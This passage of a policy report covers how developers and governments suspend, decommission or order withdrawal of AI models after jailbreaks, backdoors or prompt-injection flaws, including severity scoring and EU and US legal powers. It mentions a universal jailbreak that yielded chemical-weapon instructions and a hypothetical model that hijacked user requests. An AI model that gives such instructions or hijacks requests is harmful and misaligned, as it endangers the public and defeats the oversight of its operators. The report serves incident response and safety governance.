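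An exemption can keep the model running for a hospital or an emergency service while everyone else loses access. The developer needs to know who those customers are before the emergency. Steptoe points out that even if Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality in June, global firms might have had to decide by citizenship which of their staff could use the model. Exempt accounts also become more attractive to attackers, because they may be the only remaining way to reach the flaw.

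### When the fallback has the same flaw

A company that pays to switch models may end up no safer. The substitute, like the earlier version in a rollback, may contain the same backdoor or be open to the same prompt injections and jailbreaks. If Anthropic is right about what Opus 4.8 could already do, moving Fable 5's customers to that model did little to remove the capability that worried officials.

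The company should therefore try the reported attack and variants of it on the fallback before switching. A different kind of fallback is less likely to share the flaw but usually costs more. Suppose the company in the example could switch to an older system that isn't a language model, which would cover only 50% of the loss and cost $40 million to bring into use. An 18-day suspension would then cost $130 million, or $56 million more than with the original fallback. The extra money is wasted if the original fallback doesn't share the flaw, but if it does, switching to it provides no protection.

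A rival developer's model may be a good compromise, but a business can't count on getting enough capacity when thousands of others are switching at the same time. The withdrawn model's developer at least has the chips that used to run it.

People can also take over some of the work. Recruiters can screen CVs themselves, and hidden text won't persuade them to interview an applicant. Claims handlers can work without a model. But people are slower, and after a few years of relying on AI, a company may no longer employ enough people who know how to do the job.

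## How developers and operators decide whether to suspend or decommission

In the worked example, an 18-day suspension cost a company $74 million. Whether a suspension is worth the cost depends on what could happen if the model stays in service, and someone has to judge this quickly, usually with poor information. Before making that judgment, the company has to confirm the reported flaw, assess its severity, contain the danger and choose a repair. If it suspends the model, it also has to set conditions for returning it to service, and it should review what happened afterwards.

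Published guidance covers most of this sequence. O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages borrowed from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), is a similar plan with more practical detail. CoSAI brings together experts from industry, government and academia, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025).

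The most general guidance is NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Its GOVERN 1.7 provision calls for procedures to decommission AI systems safely. MANAGE 2.4, as reported by the legal news site Mondaq, calls for mechanisms and clear responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that don't perform as intended. According to EPIC, a US privacy organisation, NIST suggests applying protocols, resources and metrics to these decisions. But each organisation has to choose its own metrics and decide how much risk is reasonable. NIST's *Manage*, a page of the framework's online playbook, notes that a revision is under way.

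### Who has the final say

O'Brien and colleagues recommend a written response plan that says who may restrict or withdraw a model. They don't recommend a particular division of authority. CoSAI gives an example, which it tells companies to adapt:

| Activity | Final say | Does the work | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Incident commander | AI engineers | – | Legal and communications staff |
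| Investigate | AI engineers | AI engineers | Incident commander | Legal and communications staff |
| Take the model offline | Incident commander | AI engineers | Legal staff | Communications staff |
| Tell the public | Legal staff | Communications staff | Incident commander | AI engineers |
| Write the review | Incident commander | AI engineers | Legal and communications staff | – |

A company should decide in advance who can shut down a model, because senior executives may be unavailable in an emergency. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions at 1 a.m. An automatic rule cuts off nearly all users once more than 3% of answers are unsatisfactory. By 5 a.m., the security team has concluded that someone is hijacking requests to the model, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader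 consults the company's plan and shuts the model down without them. The model itself turns out to have been hijacking the requests. Without a plan, the leader might have hesitated to close a major product alone.

Deciding in advance also makes it harder for a company to override a safety rule because it is worried about losing revenue. Some companies let many employees stop the work. Any worker on a Toyota production line can trigger a pause by pulling a cord, and Amazon lets customer service staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. Giving more people this power makes a company less likely to miss a real danger, but more likely to stop unnecessarily.

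CoSAI's example has no row for bringing a model back into service. It would make sense for that decision to require agreement from someone who doesn't manage the product's sales, since pressure to restore the service grows the longer it is offline.

A business that uses another company's model needs its own plan for responding to vulnerabilities. It can't retrain the model and may not learn much about a flaw, but it can switch off its application or remove the application's tools without waiting for the developer.

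### Confirming the report

Reports may come from users, outside researchers, employees or automatic monitoring. The developer then has to separate real attacks from false alarms and authorised tests, such as attacks by people it has hired.

An engineer can usually reproduce an attack on ordinary software, but Microsoft points out that an AI model may give a harmful answer today and a different answer to the same prompt tomorrow. Suppose a jailbreak works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent. If a tester tries it ten times, there is a 60% chance that every attempt fails (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The tester needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker may be willing to try that many times, so a few failed attempts don't justify dismissing a report.

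Some vulnerability reports never reach the stage where a developer considers suspending or decommissioning a model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability reporting programmes they have. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

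OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction bind participants to secrecy, so a researcher who finds that a technique works on several companies' models may not be free to tell the other companies. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 has no such restriction.

### Judging severity

CoSAI recommends sorting incidents by severity, how far the damage could spread, legal exposure and the effect on customers. These are broad headings, and two companies could apply them to the same jailbreak and reach opposite conclusions. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a common way of scoring jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

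- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including other AI models.
- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

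A later and more detailed version from Anthropic covers only cybersecurity. It adds up the scores for the four criteria and converts the total into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Assessors can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if no quick mitigation exists, if the flaw is worse in combination with others, or if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical vulnerability in widely used software. Anthropic describes the framework as an early draft.

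The jailbreak that led to the suspension of Fable 5 is a good test of the scale. Willison (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, who says the researchers gave the model code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked it to "review the code for security issues". The table compares this with a hypothetical jailbreak, posted on a public forum, that gets a model to write working attacks on many kinds of software. The scores are illustrative and aren't Anthropic's own.

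| Criterion | Amazon's jailbreak | Invented jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same | Highest, because it speeds up even expert attackers |
| Breadth | Low, because it unlocked only routine defensive work | High, because it works on many kinds of target |
| Ease of weaponization | Probably high, because the request was simple | High, because it works on the first try |
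| Discoverability | Probably high, because many people would think of asking | Highest, because it is already public |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The two jailbreaks are about equally easy to find and use, so nearly all of the difference in their scores comes from what they give the attacker. If a trusted researcher had found the second jailbreak and kept it confidential, it would score zero for discoverability, and the developer would have to rescore it if the technique leaked.

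Scores also change as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0. This approach makes sense for judging one model but could mislead if applied to a whole industry. If jailbreaks can make five companies' models do the same dangerous task, each company can cite the other four models and score its own jailbreak at zero.

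Another weakness is that the score doesn't account for where the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the same jailbreak is much more serious in a model that can change a company's production systems than in a customer service chatbot. Anthropic modelled its scale on CVSS, a standard score for software vulnerabilities that the US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer uses to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. CISA now uses a method that also includes factors such as whether attackers are exploiting the flaw. An operator should therefore treat the developer's score as a starting point and adjust it for the data and tools its own application can reach.

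Developers also have a reason to underrate the severity of jailbreaks in their own models, because a serious one embarrasses them. Gleave, who also worked on the KataGo attacks, runs FAR.AI, an organisation that tests models for several leading developers. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and set their own timetables for repairs. Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose publishing the scoring rules and letting researchers appeal to an independent expert.

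### Containing the danger and choosing a repair

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which limits the damage, from remediation, which fixes the cause. If a user is designing a dangerous pathogen with a model's help, the developer can contain the incident by closing the user's account. Once the user has circulated the design, the developer can no longer contain that incident, but it can still prevent others from repeating it by limiting access to approved customers until a fix is ready.

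Some failures happen too quickly for people to respond. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend automatic responses where the danger is well defined, such as a filter that stops an answer before the user sees it. Slower decisions can be left to people. Security analysts sometimes let an attack continue so they can identify the attacker, although this is hard to justify if the model's next answer could do serious harm.

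Containment gives engineers time to find out whether the cause lies in the data, the model, the computers that run it or the company's own rules. They can then choose among the repairs described earlier and estimate how long each will take. A new filter might be ready in days and a full retraining in months, so the choice of repair affects how long a suspension would last. A company can also use a filter to return the model to service while retraining it.

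### Comparing the cost of staying with the cost of suspending

A company that keeps a vulnerable model in service risks an attack and also has to pay for mitigations. A simple formula gives the expected cost:

cost of staying = days × (daily chance of a serious exploit × loss × share not blocked + daily cost of the mitigation)

Suppose the repair will take 18 days, there is a 2% chance each day that someone attempts a serious exploit, and a successful attempt would cost $500 million. A filter blocks 90% of attempts and costs $0.5 million a day, mostly in false alarms. Keeping the model in service then costs 18 × (0.02 × $500 million × 0.1 + $0.5 million) = $27 million on average. Suspending it costs $74 million, so keeping it in service is cheaper.

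| Loss from a successful exploit | Expected cost of staying | Cost of suspending |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $27 million | $74 million |
| $1.8 billion | $74 million | $74 million |
| $5 billion | $189 million | $74 million |

The two options cost the same when the loss is about $1.8 billion, and suspension is cheaper when the loss is larger. A filter that blocked 99% of attempts at the same daily cost would raise this break-even point to about $18 billion. The choice can therefore depend on the estimate of how well the filter works, which is a reason to test the filter against new attacks as well as the reported one.

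The comparison leaves out intermediate options. If nearly all the risk comes from one feature, such as the ability to send payments, the company may be able to suspend only that feature for much less than $74 million.

### Objections to the calculation

The main weakness of the calculation is that nobody knows the probabilities. The break-even loss would be about $18 billion if the daily chance of an attempt were 0.2% instead of 2%, and about $180 million if it were 20%. After a report of a new kind of attack, a company could honestly defend any of these three probabilities. The chance also changes over time and may jump on the day someone publishes the technique.

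Researchers are trying to improve such estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) presents nine risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each one breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI affects the number of attackers, how often they attack and succeed, and how much harm they do. The estimates come from human experts and from language models simulating experts, and a computer combines them by running many random trials. This is better than a single guess because it shows how uncertain the result is. But the inputs are still largely opinions. The method also describes general types of attack, so a company would have to adapt it to the specific vulnerability it is assessing.

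The calculation also depends on whose losses the company counts. Suppose an exploit would do $5 billion of damage, including $4.5 billion to those who have no contract with the company, such as hospitals whose systems attackers shut down. Unless a court makes the company pay them, its own loss is $500 million. It will calculate that keeping the model in service has an expected cost of $27 million, when the expected cost to everyone is $189 million. Ignoring others' losses can also make a developer suspend a model too readily, for example if suspension would cost the company $74 million and its customers another $200 million.

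Average costs are also a poor guide when the harm is irreversible. With the original numbers, there is about a 96% chance that no exploit succeeds in 18 days (0.998¹⁸ ≈ 0.96), so most suspensions would prove unnecessary. A company can survive many of these but may not survive one disaster, and money can't bring back people who die in one. When the possible harm includes mass deaths, there is a strong case for suspending the model before calculating the costs, because it can return to service later.

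These problems are a reason to set some thresholds in advance, so that nobody has to estimate a daily probability during a crisis. O'Brien and colleagues suggest one for biological weapons. If there were clear evidence that someone had used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen, the company would call an emergency meeting. It would then limit the model to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to an older model.

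Fixed thresholds have drawbacks too. A company can't write one for a danger it hasn't imagined, so staff also need the authority to act when no threshold applies. And a threshold that depends on severity scores gives the company another reason to score a jailbreak just below it. It is probably best to use thresholds for catastrophic harm and the calculation for ordinary commercial losses, where mistakes are easier to repair.

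### Return and review

If the company suspends the model, it should write down the conditions for putting it back into service. O'Brien and colleagues call for an "extremely high bar" if the model has shown that it can cause a catastrophe, and for testing by outsiders. CoSAI recommends checking the repaired model's performance, safety and legal compliance before redeploying it.

A useful condition for ending a suspension specifies how much effort testers must put into breaking the repaired model. For example, a company might require that independent testers spend 500 hours attacking it without finding a variant above CJS-1. Requiring only that the reported jailbreak no longer works is too weak, as the KataGo experiments showed, while requiring that nobody can jailbreak the model would probably keep it offline forever.

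Contracts can discourage a developer from suspending a model. If a developer has promised customers that a model will be available 99.9% of the time, the model can be offline for only about 43 minutes a month. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that these contracts include exceptions for emergencies, so that a developer doesn't restore a dangerous model to avoid penalties.

Afterwards, the company should work out why its tests missed the flaw. CoSAI recommends a "blameless" review, which looks for causes without assigning fault, so that staff have less reason to hide mistakes. The review should produce specific tasks, each with a deadline and a person responsible. The company can also use the attacks it collected as training examples, and warn other developers whose models may have the same flaw.

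### When a suspension should become permanent

O'Brien and colleagues suggest decommissioning a model if no sufficiently robust fix is possible, but they leave open what to do when a company expects a risk to remain unresolved for a long time. In that situation, the company can consider whether a fix is foreseeable, whether the model can be used safely under restrictions, and whether an adequate substitute exists.

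A company whose assistant can make payments cannot expect a complete fix for prompt injection. But it can remove the payment tool and keep the assistant for low-risk work, so it does not need to decommission the model.

The decision is harder when a model has a backdoor whose trigger nobody can find. Retraining from scratch would produce a new model and leave the old one as dangerous as before. A safe use is also difficult to define, because the trigger could be in any text the model reads. If a clean model can do the work, the company should decommission the backdoored one.

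A hospital might have no adequate substitute for the backdoored model if it depends on the model for work that its staff can't take over immediately. This is a reason to close the model in stages, with people checking its answers in the meantime, but not to keep it indefinitely. The substitute test should mostly determine how quickly the company closes a model that has failed the other two tests.

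A company shouldn't leave a model suspended indefinitely just because nobody wants to announce its end. It can set a date, say 90 days after the suspension, by which it must either show progress towards a repair or decommission the model. Customers can then stop paying to maintain two versions of their applications.

Besides switching off the servers, a developer that decommissions a model has to warn customers, starting with those whose systems protect lives, and help them move to an alternative. It has to end access through cloud companies and other partners, some of which may hold their own copies of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that oblige these partners to comply. The developer also has to trace customers' fine-tuned versions, which may contain the same flaw. A full inventory of models in use, which CoSAI recommends keeping, makes this much easier. The developer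 has to preserve records that investigators may need and decide whether to keep the weights.

### What companies have promised

Most company policies on dangerous AI focus on models that haven't been released. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep severe risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required strong safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. These promises can be expensive to keep, but holding back a new model doesn't disrupt existing applications.

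Promises about models already in use have been less common and less uniform. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provided for updating a model's safeguards after release. xAI went further in its August 2025 risk management framework, saying it would temporarily shut down a system if keeping it running would unjustifiably increase the chance of a catastrophe. Anthropic made the most specific promise in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since replaced. If a deployed model proved too dangerous for its safeguards and no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw it and use a less capable one until the right safeguards were ready.

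These policies mainly concern what a model is capable of, so it isn't always clear how they apply to a newly reported jailbreak. Anthropic addressed jailbreaks directly in June 2026, when it promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. It also said it would create a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. But Anthropic didn't commit to suspending the model even in such a severe case, and the severity scale doesn't specify a level at which a model should be suspended.

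### Delay and false alarms

A developer has several reasons to wait too long before suspending a model. Suspension loses revenue immediately and may drive customers to a less cautious rival, and usually no exploit succeeds even if the model stays in service. In the example above, there was a 96% chance of that outcome, in which a manager who kept the model in service would have spent $9 million on the filter and saved $65 million. After a few such successes, the developer may conclude that the danger was never real.

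Fear of lawsuits can also discourage a developer from investigating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a risk could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. A developer may therefore think it safer to ignore a report than to confirm it.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest several ways to change these incentives, including penalties for companies that fail to withdraw a dangerous model promptly. Companies could also pool their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs, by paying into a fund that compensates any member that has to withdraw a model. The fund would have rules to stop members from claiming too easily.

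If suspension became too easy, however, a trivial report could be enough to take a model offline. A rival could try to get a competitor's best product suspended by finding a harmless jailbreak and describing it in alarming terms. Honest researchers could cause the same disruption by accident. If a developer suspended its model for three days to check each report, 61 reports in a year would keep the model offline for half of that year. Staff who deal with constant false alarms also tend to stop taking alarms seriously.

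O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild responses, such as a stricter filter, and a high one for shutdown. An independent body could help decide which response is appropriate. In clinical trials of Covid-19 vaccines, several companies paused after a participant fell ill, even though the vaccine might not have been the cause. A safety board investigated and recommended whether to restart, and regulators reviewed its advice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreak reports, score them by a common standard and notify every affected developer. It would also publish statistics on repair times, which would expose companies that delayed. Developers could cite its scores when rejecting trivial reports, rather than relying on their own judgement.

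## When authorities can order a model withdrawn

A government may be able to order the withdrawal of a dangerous model that its developer has decided to keep in service. The European Union's AI Act gives authorities such powers. The United States has no equivalent law, so in June 2026 officials used export control law against Fable 5. American agencies can also stop using a model themselves, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models.

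### High-risk systems in the EU

*Article 3* of the AI Act defines "withdrawal" narrowly, as preventing an AI system that is in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall takes the system out of service, or disables it, for organisations that already have it. Closing a model to new customers would therefore be a withdrawal, but taking it offline for existing customers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, would be a recall.

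The Act puts heavy duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI that serves as a safety component in a medical device. A provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A vulnerability can put a system in breach of the rules, because Article 15 requires appropriate protection against poisoned data and manipulated inputs. But "appropriate" is open to dispute when nobody knows how to remove a flaw, such as prompt injection.

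This duty isn't in force yet. It was due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed both dates. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

If a provider does nothing, national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, can act under *Article 79* of the EU AI Act. An authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled. The measure counts as justified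 if neither the European Commission nor an authority in another country objects within three months.

Authorities have had this power since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, 16 months before the first of the postponed rules apply. Until those rules apply, authorities can mainly enforce the Act's transparency rules and bans. For example, The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that a ban on "nudification" apps began on 2 December 2026. An authority could take such an app off the market because of what it does, whether or not it is vulnerable to attack.

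Article 82 of the EU AI Act lets authorities require a company to remove a risk presented by a high-risk system, even if the system complies with the Act. They might use this power if someone found a backdoor in a system that had passed all its tests.

### General-purpose models in the EU

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of tasks. Under *Article 88*, only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models, and its AI Office carries out the enforcement. National authorities can ask the Commission to act.

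*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that a developer meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request risk reduction only after an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, roughly a risk from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. Under the article's wording, a recall doesn't require this and needs only to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would probably still want an evaluation to support its case if the developer went to court.

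A developer that refuses risks a fine, even though the order is called a "request". *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion.

These powers, which the Omnibus didn't delay, took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published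 summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the spokesman Thomas Regnier as replying that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. By early December, there was no public sign that it had ordered any of these measures. It may also lack the staff to order them often. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people.

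### The export control letter

The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which uses such letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that these letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. BIS had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

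Commerce relied on two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One concerns items that might reach foreign military intelligence. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The order could reach foreign nationals inside the United States because releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Anthropic therefore couldn't comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, and it couldn't check its users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig notes that many companies also build a model into internal tools and automated systems, so a request may come from a foreign employee whose name Anthropic never sees. Shutting the models down for everyone was the only quick way to be sure of complying.

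### Whether using a model is an export

Fable 5 users send prompts and receive answers while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so it is unclear whether Anthropic is exporting anything. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology doesn't release it. The rules for deemed exports also exclude ordinary software in compiled form, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because those controls hadn't traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet.

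Commerce could reply that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because foreign laboratories can use its answers to train their own models. Anthropic itself has accused foreign companies of doing this. Rozenshtein also suggests that a model's instructions for building certain cyberattack tools might themselves be a controlled export, because the export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, including those tools.

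But the letter named the models rather than particular answers. The military-intelligence provision also concerns users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that the legal basis is "novel and uncertain", while Rozenshtein considers it at least plausible.

### Export controls as a response to a jailbreak

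The best argument for using export controls is that they were available. No American law specifies when the government can order an unsafe model taken offline, and passing one could take months. If a jailbreak really gave foreign spies a powerful cyber weapon, the government would need to act within hours. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, described the reported jailbreak in roughly those terms.

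An order based on nationality is poorly suited to this danger, however, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, it could have obeyed the order while leaving the flaw open to everyone in the United States who wasn't a foreign national. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warns that controls on the weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

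Critics also objected to how Commerce made the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that the letter didn't need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained about policy made through private letters to individual companies. Two Democrats and two Republicans had already written to Commerce on 18 June to ask whether other models had the same capability and whether Commerce had judged them by the same standard (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

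In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Speed matters in an emergency, but the government has never published evidence that this was one.

### The June executive order

Ten days before the letter, the president had issued an executive order on advanced AI, but it gives no one the power to withdraw a model. S&P Global describes a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted early users.

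Export controls may make the arrangement less voluntary in practice. When a member of Congress asked how the government could get the next company to cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that at the administration's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved.

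In July, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), but the bill creates no powers unless Congress passes it.

### Government agencies as customers

A federal agency can stop using a model without ordering anyone else to stop. The White House Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, which is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including tests before deployment, continuing monitoring and human oversight. If a system doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it until it does, and must end its use if the agency can't adequately reduce the risk.

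An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system, for example if following it would seriously impede critical work. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, and it applies only to the government's own use. If an agency stops using a chatbot to assess benefit claims, everyone else can keep using it. There seems to be no public case of an agency dropping a language model under this rule because of a vulnerability.

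The Pentagon used a different power when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, after a dispute over contract terms. A federal judge in California found that the decision was retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. But Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. Although neither case concerned a flaw in a model, they suggest that developers can't easily predict how far a court will defer to national security claims.

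### Orders to delete a model

The FTC has gone further and required companies to destroy models. It alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, misled users about face recognition, kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition technology. Under a settlement that became final in May 2021, Everalbum had to delete the models it had built with this data. Everalbum probably lost little, because the company said it had already trained a replacement without the photos.

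In March 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about a weight-loss app for children. The government alleged that they had collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. The companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

Both orders depended on how the companies had obtained their data, not on whether the models worked well or could be attacked. The FTC came closer to a safety case in December 2023, when the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to stop using face recognition for five years and to delete models built from its customers' images. The FTC alleged that the system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves and that Rite Aid hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent this. A developer that hid a serious vulnerability while advertising its model as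 secure might face a similar case for deceiving customers, but there is no known deletion order over a jailbreak or backdoor.

### Repair, proof and appeal

The powers differ in whether a developer gets time to repair the model and in how it can get an order lifted.

| Power | Can the developer repair first? | What ends the order? | How can the developer challenge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU national authorities | Yes, within 15 working days at most | The system complies with the Act | National courts |
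| European Commission | Usually, since talks may come first | The developer complies or makes binding commitments | EU courts |
| US export control letter | Only if officials choose to allow it | BIS sends a new letter | Federal court, on limited grounds |
| US agency's own use | Yes, but the agency stops using the system meanwhile | The system meets the minimum practices or gets a waiver | Mostly through contract disputes |
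| FTC deletion order | No, but it can train a new model on lawful data | Nothing restores the deleted model | Contest the case instead of settling |

Fifteen working days, or about three weeks, was enough time for Anthropic to train its new classifier for Fable 5, and a developer could also fine-tune a model in that time. But fully retraining a large model can take longer, so a company that needs to do so would have to restrict or withdraw the system in the meantime.

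None of these powers comes with a fixed technical test of whether a repair works. The Commission can close a case once a developer makes a binding promise to reduce the risk, possibly before anyone has shown that the measures work. In the Fable 5 case, HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the controls would last until BIS sent another letter. The members of Congress asked what criteria Commerce would use to lift the controls and who would decide. When Commerce let some organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, its secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. Government researchers tested Anthropic's new classifier, but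 Commerce hasn't published what result would have been good enough.

Developers have clearer rights in the EU. A recital included in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* extends the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation to developers of general-purpose models. Authorities must give the exact grounds for a measure and normally allow the developer at least ten working days to respond before they impose it. In urgent cases, they can act first and hear the developer afterwards.

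An American export order is harder to challenge in court. The 2018 law exempts BIS from most of the ordinary rules for court review of agency decisions, so a challenger generally has to argue that BIS exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic didn't sue over the Fable 5 letter, but one of its customers did: Legion, an American legal software company with developers working from Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026). The court therefore never decided whether using a model over the internet is an export, and BIS could still send another such letter.

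### Copies of open weights

Authorities can't use these powers to recall open weights that people have already downloaded. Each order binds a company or agency that officials can identify, and a developer that obeys one can't disable other people's copies. An EU authority could order a bank to stop using a high-risk system built on downloaded weights, but it would first have to learn that the bank was using it. People who run a model privately to commit crimes are much harder to find.

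Another gap in export controls is that they exempt software that has been widely disseminated. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this is a plausible defence even for Fable 5, whose weights Anthropic never published. The defence would be much stronger for a model that anyone can download.

An order can take one model offline while similar capabilities remain available elsewhere. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7 could write the same exploit code that Fable 5 wrote in Amazon's report. Kimi comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of many of its models.
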